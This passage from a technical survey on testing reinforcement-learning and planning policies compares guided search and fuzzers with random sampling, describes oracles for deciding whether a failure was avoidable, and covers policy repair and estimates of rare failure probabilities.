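Testing software may also have limited the use of best-first search. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for testing learned policies that requires only two functions from a simulator, one to advance it by a step and one to reset it, which are the functions that common simulators offer. Without a function for restoring a saved state, a search has to use replay, as Go-Explore does here.

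### The methods beside A\*

| Method | Waiting list | Duplicate detection | Estimate | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | open list, lowest *g* + *h* first | exact | cost still to go | cheapest path, if the estimate is admissible |
| Depth-first search (Mario) | latest state with an untried move | skips visited states | none | none about the network's failures |
| Random tree | every node, chosen by distance to a random target | rejects most states that resemble earlier ones | severity and closeness of a collision | none after a limited number of samples |
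| Monte Carlo tree search | whole tree, followed down from the root | none, since a node is a list of seeds | average reward, plus a bonus for rarely tried seeds | approaches the best path as the number of runs grows without limit |
| Reinforcement learning | none | none | learned from whole episodes | none |
| Go-Explore | pool of cells, chosen at random by score | same step and similar disturbance | learned value, raised for neglected cells | none |

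## Does guided search find more failures than random sampling at the same cost?

Random sampling needs no heuristic and no training, so a guided search has to find enough extra failures to make up for the resources its guidance uses. The potential gain depends on how rarely a random run fails.

Suppose the environment makes *n* choices among *A* options, and exactly one sequence of choices leads to a failure. A random run follows that sequence with probability 1/*A*^*n*, so *m* independent runs find the failure with probability

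1 − (1 − 1/*A*^*n*)^*m*.

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that random search can fail even with a perfect model of the world. With 10 options per choice and 1,000 runs, the probability of success is about 63% for three choices and 0.00001% for ten.

Usually more than one sequence fails. If *K* of them do, *K*/*A*^*n* replaces 1/*A*^*n* in the formula.

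| Choices | Failing sequences | Chance that 1,000 random runs find a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 10 million | 63% |
| 10 | 100 million | 99.996% |

In the third row, only three of the episode's ten choices matter. The failure occurs with any of the 10 million combinations of the other seven, so it is as easy to find as in the first row. The difficulty for random sampling therefore depends on how many choices have to be right, however long the episode is.

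With a perfect guide, the score would improve as soon as the search tried each right choice. If the simulator can restore saved states, the search would then need at most 10 tries per choice. For ten choices, that is at most 100 simulated steps, while random sampling would need 10 billion runs on average. For three choices, guided search would need at most 30 steps, and random sampling would need 1,000 runs on average. But if the score stays flat until the last choice, the guide doesn't help, and the search is on a plateau like those in protocol models.

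### When random runs almost never succeed

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that check physical systems controlled by software, is a good test of this reasoning. In its falsification category, tools look for inputs that make a system violate a temporal-logic requirement, usually by lowering the robustness. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) also includes results for uniform random sampling.

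The table compares random sampling with ForeSee, a tool designed to avoid the masking problem of ordinary robustness. ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose a part of the formula, then lowers that part's robustness by hill climbing. The published averages leave out unsuccessful trials, which makes a method that often fails look more efficient than it is. Each figure here is the total number of simulations divided by the number of violations found, assuming that every unsuccessful trial used its full 1,500 simulations.

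| Requirement | Random: successful trials | Random: simulations per violation | ForeSee: successful trials | ForeSee: simulations per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 695 |
| Neural network holds a magnet in position | 10 | 39 | 10 | 73 |
| The same, with a looser tolerance | 0 | none in 15,000 | 9 | 493 |
| Car's speed stays below 120 | 0 | none in 15,000 | 8 | 848 |
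| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after changing into it | 3 | 4,432 | 10 | 40 |

Guidance increased the number of simulations needed by a factor of about 90 on the engine-speed requirement and reduced it by a factor of about 110 on the fourth-gear requirement. The two magnet rows are the most informative because they use the same system and neural network. With the normal tolerance, random sampling needed about half as many simulations as ForeSee. Loosening the tolerance slightly made violations so rare that random sampling found none.

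In this part of the competition, teams could choose how to describe the input signals, such as how often the throttle may change. Some of the difference between the methods may come from that choice rather than the search.

### Steering by novelty

Most research on fuzzing learned policies has tried to improve on random testing by favouring unusual behaviour. MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang published in 2022, keeps a pool of starting configurations and repeats four steps:

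1. Pick a configuration from the pool, favouring those with high *sensitivity*, meaning that a small change to the configuration changes the policy's total reward a lot.
2. Change it slightly at random and run the policy.
3. If the policy fails, record the failure.
4. Otherwise, add the new configuration to the pool if its reward is lower than its parent's or if its sequence of states is unusual.

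The last condition is the coverage guidance. MDPFuzz measures how familiar a sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, … is by

*p*(*s*₀) × the product of *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)/*p*(*s*ₜ) over all steps *t*,

where *p* is the estimated density of a state, or of a pair of successive states, among those already seen. A low value means that the sequence is new. An episode of 300 states requires about 600 density calculations.

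Pang's team reported that their fuzzer found more failures with coverage guidance than without it. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) found that their code included a version without guidance for only one of the four tasks. That version computed coverage and then ignored the result, which slowed it down needlessly. On another task, the pool stored the final states of episodes instead of their starting states. After the replication team fixed the errors and added the missing versions, the fuzzer without coverage guidance found more failures on three of the four tasks.

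They then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. On every task, the simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as the other, including 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. Computing coverage more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation takes most of the time.

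Both fuzzers beat random testing on six of the seven tasks, so changing promising configurations did help. The exception was Lunar Lander, where a policy lands a spacecraft and about 0.5% of starting configurations lead to failure. This was the hardest task, so guidance should have had the most room to improve on random testing. A scan of four million configurations also showed that the failures were concentrated in certain regions, but neither fuzzer exploited this. Guidance can help when failures are rare, but only if it directs the search towards them.

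### More failures per test, fewer tests per hour

A guide that raises the failure rate can still lose to random testing if it takes too long. Let *p* be the share of random tests that fail and *q* the share of guided tests that fail. If a random test takes time *t*, guidance adds time *g* per test, and preparing the guide takes time *G*, then in a total time *T*

- random testing finds about *p*·*T*/*t* failures;
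- guided search finds about *q*·(*T* − *G*)/(*t* + *g*).

Kang, You and colleagues ran the most direct test of this trade-off in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). They gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on the same hardware and repeated every experiment five times. In the MountainCar task, an underpowered car must swing its way out of a valley, and in the BipedalWalker task, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground. The team used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completed the same test.

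| Method | What it favours | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | sensitive configurations | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| QDFuzz | low reward within each kind of behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | unusual tests from a generative network | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | novelty, low reward and sensitivity | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
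| SeqDivFuzz | runs unlike earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

On the two simpler tasks, only MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing, and on MountainCar it found just 2% more. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz found 9% fewer crashes than random testing, even though 5.56% of its tests produced a crash compared with 1.81% of random tests, because it completed fewer than a third as many tests.

In CARLA, three of the five fuzzers beat random testing. A random test there takes about 18 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second on BipedalWalker. Adding a tenth of a second of guidance to each test therefore has almost no effect on how many tests can run in a fixed time in CARLA, but halves the number on BipedalWalker.

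CureFuzz looked much better in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, which introduced it. It found 658 crashes on BipedalWalker, compared with 126 for the original MDPFuzz, but that evaluation did not include random testing. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discard configurations aggressively, and in Kang's benchmark they ran out of them on the two simpler tasks well before the 12 hours ended. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, the same as its number of starting configurations. It probably discarded each one after its first crash, so its low total may be due more to this rule than to its measure of novelty.

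### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Kang's team counted two crashes as different if they had different starting configurations or different trajectories. In a continuous simulator, this excludes little more than exact repeats, so they also grouped the crashes by the behaviour that led to them. MDPFuzz found the most crashes of any fuzzer in CARLA, 291, but they fell into only two groups, the fewest in the results. Random testing's 157 crashes fell into about six groups, and G-Model's 188 into about ten. Random testing therefore revealed more kinds of crash than MDPFuzz, despite finding fewer crashes overall.

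Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, found a similar conflict when they tested robot-arm policies by injecting faults, such as swapping two objects in an instruction or delaying the commands to one arm. Their method, EAST, plans its tests to cover every permitted combination of task, policy and fault type. They compared it with choosing randomly among the permitted faults and with always taking the first applicable fault. Each method had 600 tests across six tasks and two policies. A failure signature summarizes the safety-related behaviour in a run, so runs that fail in the same way have the same signature.

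| Method | Valid tests | Safety failures | Failure rate in valid tests | Distinct failure signatures | Combinations targeted, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 35.3% | 27 | 74 |
| Random legal faults | 546 | 197 | 36.1% | 39 | 59–63 |
| Fixed rule | 600 | 248 | 41.3% | 8 | 12 |

EAST and random faults may be equally good at causing failures, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their failure rates runs from −2.22 to +0.57 percentage points. EAST covered more of the planned combinations, but random faults exposed more kinds of failure. The fixed rule had the highest failure rate but exposed the fewest kinds of failure.

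EAST chooses all its tests before running any, so this result is weak evidence about searches that learn from earlier runs. Such a search couldn't have gained much here anyway, because 36% of random tests already fail, and even a perfect search could raise the failure rate by a factor of only 2.8.

A search can also aim for variety. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) divided a policy's possible behaviours into a 50-by-50 grid. For Lunar Lander, the axes were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. One of the paper's methods, MAP-Elites, keeps the lowest-reward test in each cell and creates new tests by modifying these. Novelty Search ignores reward and looks only for new behaviour. QDFuzz in Kang's benchmark comes from this work.

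Each method ran 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds. The table shows how many more or fewer failing configurations each method found than random testing. In Taxi, a policy collects and delivers passengers on a grid.

| Method | Bipedal Walker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| Novelty Search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about the same | −27% |

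On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites also found failures in almost three times as many cells as random testing. MDPFuzz gained nothing on this task in the replication, so a different kind of guidance can help where MDPFuzz's did not. On the other two tasks, no method found failures in significantly more cells than random testing, so MAP-Elites's 30% gain on Bipedal Walker came mostly from finding more failures of the same kinds.

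The comparison also depends on how variety is measured. In Lunar Lander, the failures found by MAP-Elites and Novelty Search began with more varied landings than those from random testing, but their final states were up to 30% closer together. The policy often touched down in different places and then hit the same edge of the landscape.

### What a fair comparison has to count

The budget should count everything the search runs, ideally in simulator steps. A test that ends after 20 steps uses far fewer than one that runs for 300, and a fuzzer that stops repetitive runs early can fit in more tests. MDPFuzz also makes an extra run for every sensitivity it measures. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted the tests that filled the initial pool toward each fuzzer's 5,000-test budget.

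A count of simulator steps excludes the guide's computing time, so a comparison should also report total time. For example, DreamTest's lead over random sampling doesn't account for its training, which took at least three hours. In three hours, random testing completes about 111,000 episodes on a task as fast as BipedalWalker in Kang's benchmark. Training can still be worthwhile if the same guide is used for many searches or if each simulation is slow.

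Human effort is harder to measure. For ARCH-COMP, the ATheNA team reverse-engineered the model and wrote a separate scoring function for each requirement. One of these functions rewards throttle settings close to 35%, 0% and 50%, in that order. Khandait and colleagues report how many simulations ATheNA used, but that count doesn't include the work of finding such settings. The choice of behaviour grid raises the same problem. On Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with one choice of grid axes and about 20% fewer with another.

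Repeated runs are essential because the results vary so much. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes in CARLA with a standard deviation of about 160, so a single run could easily have fallen below random testing's 157. In the Java experiments, using only the default search order made some heuristics look better than they were. Repeated runs on one policy don't show how the fuzzer would do on others, and Kang and colleagues tested only one trained policy per task.

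Guided search has beaten random sampling most clearly on the ARCH-COMP requirements that random inputs almost never violate, and to a lesser extent in CARLA, where each test is slow. It has mostly failed to beat random sampling where tests are fast and the guide is slow, or where a large share of random tests already fail. A tester can find out which case applies by starting with a small batch of random runs. In ARCH-COMP, 100 random simulations would use less than 7% of a trial's budget. They would almost certainly include a violation of the engine-speed requirement, and about 93% of the time they would include a violation of the normal magnet requirement.

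## When is a failure found by search the policy's fault?

A protocol that lets two processes use the printer at once is wrong whatever the scheduler did, but a car that crashes may have had no way to avoid it, as in the crosswalk tests where the pedestrian was to blame. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) found in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* that at least half of the failures in their Lunar Lander test states were unavoidable. Most of the failure counts in the fuzzing comparisons above do not separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. Separating them requires a *test oracle*, a procedure that decides whether observed behaviour counts as wrong.

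### Comparing the policy with a better one

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, call a state a bug if some other policy would do better from there. Let *V*^π(*s*) be the value that the policy π achieves from state *s*, and *V*\*(*s*) the best value that any policy can achieve. Then *s* is a bug if

|*V*^π(*s*) − *V*\*(*s*)| > 0.

The value can be the cost of reaching a goal, or simply 1 or 0 depending on whether the policy fails.

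The action the policy takes in a bug state may be good, because the definition covers everything that happens afterwards. Jain and colleagues point out that if a car accelerates towards a wall, the state 27 steps earlier, when it turned a corner, is a bug too. A narrower definition would count only states where the action itself is wrong, but it can miss real failures. Suppose two adjoining rooms each have an exit, moving carries no penalty, and the policy walks back and forth between the rooms forever. The policy never gets out, but each move is harmless because a good policy could still leave from the other room.

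Deciding exactly whether a state is a bug requires finding the best value achievable from it, which is as hard as optimal planning. If a computer could do that quickly, there would be little reason to train a policy. Practical oracles therefore confirm some bugs and miss others.

One way to decide is to use bounds on the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal. Suppose the policy reaches its goal at a cost of 20. A lower bound of 12 doesn't show whether the policy could have done better, because the optimal cost could be anywhere from 12 to 20. An upper bound of 15 proves that the state is a bug and that the policy's cost is at least 5 higher than necessary. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that comparing the bounds for two different states doesn't help, because any bug confirmed that way could also be confirmed by the upper bound alone. The admissible heuristics that A\* relies on are lower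 bounds, so they cannot confirm a bug by themselves, and the oracle has to find a better solution than the policy's.

The experiments used two main oracles to look for a lower-cost plan than the policy's. The lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions and runs the policy from each resulting state. The other oracle uses Aras, a program that improves existing plans. In Gripper, a planning problem about a robot that carries balls between rooms, the policy solved all 35 tasks, but Aras found a lower-cost plan from 90% of the test states and lookahead found one from 15%. In Blocksworld, lookahead found one from 49% of the test states and Aras from 20%.

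A second policy can also provide the better solution. Kang's team used such an oracle, counting a crash only if another trained policy completed the same test. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) develop oracles of this type for classical planning in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*.

### Comparing a scene with an easier one

Eniser and Gros's team judge whether a failure was avoidable without looking for a better policy. In their Highway task, a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane road. If the policy gets through heavy traffic but crashes when one of the other cars is removed, the crash was avoidable, because the driving decisions that worked in the heavier traffic would still have worked. An oracle like this, which checks how the result changes when the input changes in a known way, is called *metamorphic*.

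More precisely, a state *t* is easier than *s* if every policy for *s* has a counterpart for *t* that succeeds whenever the first one does. Let *P*^π be the policy's probability of failure and *P*\* the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If the policy fails more often from *t* than from *s*, then

*P*^π(*t*) > *P*^π(*s*) ≥ *P*\*(*s*) ≥ *P*\*(*t*),

so some other policy does better from *t*, and *t* is a bug. The oracle creates up to 500 slightly harder versions of each test state and looks for one that the policy handles better. The changes have to be small. If the harder version is much harder, the policy will probably fail there too, and the comparison reveals nothing.

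Highway is simple enough for an exact oracle, which found an average of 588.7 bugs. The metamorphic oracle found 553.2 of them, or 94%. It estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and made up to 500 comparisons per state, so some apparent differences could be due to chance.

A faster version runs each scene once with a fixed random seed. If the policy fails in the easier scene and succeeds in the harder one, some policy could have avoided the failure with that seed. But that policy might do worse with other seeds, so the original decision may still have been sensible. In Lunar Lander, 98% of the cases found this way were also bugs under the stricter definition.

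The method of Eniser and colleagues requires only a simulator that can load an altered state and fix the seed, and someone who knows what makes a scene easier. In Highway, the other cars never change speed or lane, so removing one can only make the scene easier. If other drivers react, removing a car may let the one behind it speed up, which makes the comparison unreliable. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) shows how to generate the comparisons automatically for classical planning. Its oracles found bugs much faster than search-based ones, and combining the two kinds almost always worked best.

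### Safe states and faults

When the environment also makes choices, a policy can be safe in a stronger sense. A state is *safe* if some policy is certain to avoid failure from there, whatever the environment does. The value function for a fixed policy, given at the start, took the maximum over the environment's choices. The best value also takes the minimum over the agent's actions:

*V*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is a fail state; otherwise *V*(*s*) = the minimum over all actions *a* of the maximum of *V*(*s*′) over all *s*′ in *T*(*s*, *a*).

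A state is safe if this value is 0. In the following example, a car approaches a slower vehicle and can hold its speed or brake. Where the table lists two next states, the environment determines which one occurs.

| State | Next if it holds speed | Next if it brakes | Policy's choice | *V*^π | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Middle | Far | hold | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | Middle or Near | Far | hold | 1 | 0 |
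| Near | Close | Middle or Close | brake | 1 | 1 |
| Close | Crash | Near or Crash | brake | 1 | 1 |
| Crash | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The calculation of the last column starts with 1 for Crash and 0 for every other state, then applies the formula repeatedly. In the first round, Close becomes 1, because both actions can lead to Crash. In the second, Near becomes 1, because both actions can lead to Close. In the third, holding speed in Middle gets the value 1, but braking gets 0, so Middle stays at 0 and the values stop changing. The starting values matter because setting every state to 1 would also satisfy the formula, with Far and Middle each getting their 1 from the other.

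The policy can crash from every state, but only Far and Middle are bugs, because no policy is certain to avoid a crash from Near or Close. Jain and colleagues define a *fault* as a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The only fault here is holding speed in Middle. Holding speed in Far is not a fault because Middle is still safe. In Near and Close the policy brakes, which is the best it can do.

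This definition does not depend on probability. If the worse outcome occurs 1% of the time in each of Middle, Near and Close, the direct path from Far to a crash has a probability of one in a million, but holding speed in Middle is still a fault.

### From a failing path to the decision that caused it

Jain's team turned these definitions into a testing method and tried it on 13 planning and control problems. In one, a truck carries packages along a line and must not drive past either end, although its brakes sometimes fail to slow it. For most problems, they trained several small networks and tested the best one that was still unsafe.

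The method first looks for a path to a fail state. It follows the policy from a random initial state and chooses the environment's outcomes with a heuristic much like HSF-SPIN's formula rules. If several outcomes look equally good, it searches further ahead, one layer at a time, until a single state has the lowest estimate. This gets it off plateaus, but it has no open list, so it can't return to states it passed over.

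In the problems with uncertain outcomes, using the heuristic to choose outcomes found many more failing paths than choosing them at random, except in Blocksworld, where no version found any. The advantage was clearest when the lookahead had no depth limit, which also took by far the most time. Each version had 1,000 attempts rather than equal time, so some of the advantage came from extra computation. The four control problems were deterministic, so there were no outcomes to choose between.

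The method then works backwards along the failing path and decides whether each state was safe, reusing earlier results. A path that starts in a safe state and ends in a fail state must contain at least one fault, because somewhere it steps from a safe state to an unsafe one. The depth-first algorithm TarjanSafe found a fault in 86% of the failing paths, and almost always exactly one. In the remaining cases, the initial state must already have been unsafe or the analysis must have failed to finish. Checking a single state usually took a fraction of a second.

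They also tested a stricter criterion, that a policy can avoid failure while departing from the original at most *r* times in a run. If one departure is enough, the defect looks easy to repair. But this version was no faster at confirming bugs, and it confirmed far fewer, for a reason the five-state example shows. A car that brakes whenever it reaches Middle stays safe, but it may return to Middle forever and depart from the original policy each time. No finite *r* can therefore confirm Middle as a bug, although changing the action in that one state repairs the policy.

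### Three ways to decide whether a state is safe

TarjanSafe tries the actions in a state until it finds one whose outcomes all look safe. If an outcome leads back to a state that it is still exploring, it provisionally treats that state as safe. It can't record provisional results until it has finished the whole group of mutually reachable states, which causes the repeated work described earlier.

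Working backwards from the fail states avoids this repetition. In the example, Crash makes Close unsafe and Close makes Near unsafe. The process stops at Middle, where braking is still a safe choice. But a short condition such as "some package is off the line" can describe an enormous number of fail states. Schmalz and Jain found that this method ran out of memory on their benchmarks while still listing the fail states. A compact representation of whole sets of states solved that problem, but it also became too large for memory after a few backward steps.

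Their own algorithm, iPI, repairs a candidate policy. If it starts with the policy in the table, the first pass follows that policy from Far, marks Close and Near as unsafe, and changes the action in Middle to braking. The second pass visits only Far and Middle, finds nothing unsafe, and stops. In general, every inconclusive pass marks at least one new unsafe state, so there can't be more passes than states.

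In the next table, *n* is the number of states, *m* the number of actions added up over all states, and *b* the largest number of outcomes an action can have. The best cases assume that a safe policy exists, and all entries leave out constant factors.

| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | states visited by the smallest safe policy | at least 2^*m* |
| Backward from fail states | number of fail states | *b*·*m* |
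| iPI | states visited by the smallest safe policy | *b*·*m*·*n* |

For the 42-state model on which TarjanSafe follows more than a million paths, *m* is 42 and *b* is 2. The worst-case formulas give 84 for the backward method and 3,528 for iPI.

TarjanSafe was about as fast as iPI on most benchmarks because both quickly found a safe loop or a proof that none existed. In the Flappy Bird problem, where iPI had its exponential advantage, a bird moves up or down between obstacles, and each move may also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right edge, it starts again on the left, so a safe policy has to keep it flying forever. Safe states therefore belong to large groups of mutually reachable states, which TarjanSafe handles poorly. The two algorithms did not differ significantly on unsafe states, because an algorithm can prove a state unsafe without following every path.

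### Was the task possible at all?

Some failures occur because the task is impossible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, which gives each task to a search program as well as to the agent. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the search finds a plan, and to the environment if no plan exists.

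AIProbe uses heuristic search to look for success instead of failure. It divides the range of each variable into 100 bins and estimates the distance to the goal by summing the differences in bin numbers. It then simulates random action sequences of that length, recalculates the estimate, and backtracks when it reaches a forbidden state. The search calls the simulator but doesn't use the agent's policy. The table gives averages for sets of 10,000 generated tasks.

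| Domain | Search found a plan | No plan exists, according to AIProbe | Agent failed although a plan existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 263 |
| Three cooperating agents | 9,939 | 48 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 268 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 |

The lava agent failed on about 6,800 tasks, none of which had a solution. This is a useful check on the method, because the agent plans with an accurate model of the grid and should solve every solvable task.

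In Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 tasks, so most remained undecided. AIProbe's "no plan" verdicts are also less reliable than its plans, because sampling action sequences can't prove that no plan exists. With 30 minutes per task on one set of Flappy Bird tasks, breadth-first search proved only 20 impossible, while AIProbe's search classified 817 as impossible. Mehta and colleagues write that they check such cases with breadth-first search, but that is hard to reconcile with how few it could decide. Some of the 817 verdicts may only mean that the search ended without finding a plan.

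AIProbe also assumes that an action sequence always has the same effect. It could not separate the two kinds of error for BipedalWalker because small variations in the physics engine made the results unpredictable.

### Repairing the policy

Once a tester knows where a policy could have done better, training can start from those states. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, paused training at regular intervals to test the policy with a metamorphic oracle. They then started up to about half of the later episodes from the bugs they found. Compared with ordinary training at similar reward levels, this clearly reduced bugs in Lunar Lander and a highway task. The reduction was small in two other tasks, and the results were mixed in the last two.

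They counted bugs in the same pool of states that supplied the starting points, so some of the improvement may not extend to other states. They also warn that training can overfit when bugs are few, and that on hard tasks the policy may forget how to handle ordinary starting positions.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, found that ordinary retraining can make more scenarios unsafe than it repairs. Their driving policy was unsafe in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. Retraining the whole network on unsafe scenarios repaired about 111 of them but made 593 previously safe scenarios unsafe. Guan and Li's method leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second one to correct its output. The correction applies only when learned estimates indicate that the original policy is heading toward failure but the car can still return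 to a state that policy handles safely. This method repaired 117 scenarios and made 13 safe ones unsafe.

In one scenario, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a car from the side after 14.1 seconds. The corrected policy first intervened at 9.0 seconds and avoided the collision by speeding up. When Guan and Li removed that first correction and kept the later ones, the car crashed, so a repair limited to the last moments before the collision would have come too late.

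A repair can come with a proof if there is a mathematical model of the system's motion. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues study controllers that take one fixed action in each cell of the state space in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026). Their program calculates a region that contains every state the controller could reach. If the region includes an unsafe state, the program looks for a different action one step earlier, and goes back another step whenever no alternative is safe. It then changes the action only in the affected cells.

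The program repaired all five cruise-control policies and proved that each would never hit a lead vehicle travelling at constant speed. In another driving task, 1,000 simulated episodes had shown no unsafe behaviour, but the proof failed for the original policy. Changing 39 cells made the proof succeed. Those cells may have contained rare failures that the episodes missed, or the calculated region may have been too large. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few dimensions.

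Proving a fault is harder than finding a failure. The tester has to show that some policy is safe from one state whatever the environment does, and that no policy is safe from one of the possible next states. Jain's team could show both because their models list every action and every outcome, which a realistic driving simulator does not. In a driving simulator, a tester can try other actions from an earlier moment. If one of them avoids the crash, the crash was avoidable under those conditions. If none does, it remains unclear whether the policy was at fault.

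## What do the failures found, or a search that finds none, say about risk?

A fault shows that a policy can make a bad decision, but not how often that decision will end in a crash. If a search finds no failures, what that shows depends on whether the search finished.

If a search expands every reachable state in the finite model of the car-following example and finds no collision, the model contains none, because any path to a collision would run through states the search has tested. A search that stops when its time or memory runs out may have missed a collision. The size of such a search is a poor guide to what it missed. In the fleet model, for example, much smaller searches found an error that the 34-day search had missed. Every search in a continuous simulator is incomplete, because none can try every possible braking force.

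### Why found failures are not a failure rate

Suppose that the two dangerous sequences described earlier are the only ways for the lead vehicle to cause a collision. It brakes four times in a row with a probability of about 0.000006 and follows the ten-step sequence with a probability of about 0.00108, so about one episode in 920 ends in a collision. A guided search might produce the first collision in 90 of its 200 runs and the second in 10. Half of its runs would then end in a collision, but that fraction doesn't estimate the car's collision rate, because the search steers its runs toward collisions.

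*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) defines the crash rate as a sum over crash scenarios, each weighted by its probability. Counting the failures a search finds instead weights each scenario by how strongly the search favors it. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) shows this effect in tests of a commercial driving planner, using random simulation and two guided methods, including adaptive stress testing. Increasing one setting of the guided search raised the failure rate and the severity of the crashes, while reducing another lowered the failure rate and brought the results closer to those of random simulation.

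Near-duplicates also distort the count. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the tested car drove.

If the probability of each failing path is known, the probabilities of the distinct paths found add up to a lower bound on the failure rate. *High-Level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) defines a counterexample to a probability limit as a finite set of failing runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. If the limit is one crash in a thousand episodes, the ten-step sequence alone is a counterexample. A counterexample made of sequences as unlikely as the four brakings would need more than 160 of them. This works only when the environment's choices are discrete, because any single path in a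 continuous simulator has probability zero.

### Ten thousand episodes without a failure

Plain random sampling gives an upper bound even when it finds nothing. If the policy fails with probability *p* in each episode, then *n* independent episodes all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

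After 10,000 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 episodes. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 episodes are too few to establish that. A policy that fails once in 5,000 episodes on average would pass all 10,000 about 14% of the time.

The bound assumes that each episode is drawn independently from the situations the policy will face, and that nobody changes the policy during the test. Ten thousand runs of a guided search don't meet the first condition, because the search uses earlier runs to choose later ones. They may be more likely to expose a failure, but if they expose none, the bound doesn't apply.

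Sampling takes a long time when the acceptable failure rate is very low. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) modeled hazards at intersections and found that the probability of a minor accident within 9,100 hours of operation was about 0.001 for a driving policy with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ in hazardous states, and about 0.012 for one with ten times that rate. The paper states that demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁶ for a driving policy "may be very challenging". Plain sampling would require three million episodes without a failure. At 18 seconds per episode, the time of a random CARLA test in Kang and colleagues' benchmark, this would take 1.7 years on one machine.

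### Using the score to estimate a probability

*Importance splitting* uses the same kind of score as a guided search, but also estimates the probability of failure. It uses the score to divide the path to failure into levels, copies the runs that reach each level, and continues each copy with new random choices. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next.

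In the car-following example, the score could be the smallest gap so far. Suppose one run in ten gets from each level to the next. The program starts with 1,000 runs, and whenever 100 of them reach a level, it makes ten copies of each.

| Level | Runs continued from the level before | Runs that reach this level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below 10 m | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Gap below 5 m | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
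| Gap below 2 m | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Collision | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, although the program has produced 100 collisions. It has run 4,000 stretches of driving, most shorter than an episode. Plain sampling with 4,000 full episodes would find no collision 67% of the time.

If every run at a level has the same chance of reaching the next, the relative variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of (1 − *p*ᵢ)/(*N*·*p*ᵢ) over the levels, where *p*ᵢ is the share of runs that get through level *i* and *N* is the number of runs per level. Here that is 4 × 0.9/100 = 0.036, or a typical error of about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 episodes to be as precise. In practice, the advantage is smaller because copies of the same run share a history.

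Splitting needs a simulator that can restore a saved state or replay an episode up to that state. *Subset simulation* avoids this requirement by working with whole test configurations. It randomly changes configurations that have reached a level, and accepts or rejects the changes so that likely configurations remain more common than unlikely ones. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) gives the same product of conditional probabilities for subset simulation and combines the method with importance sampling, described below.

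### Estimates for automated driving

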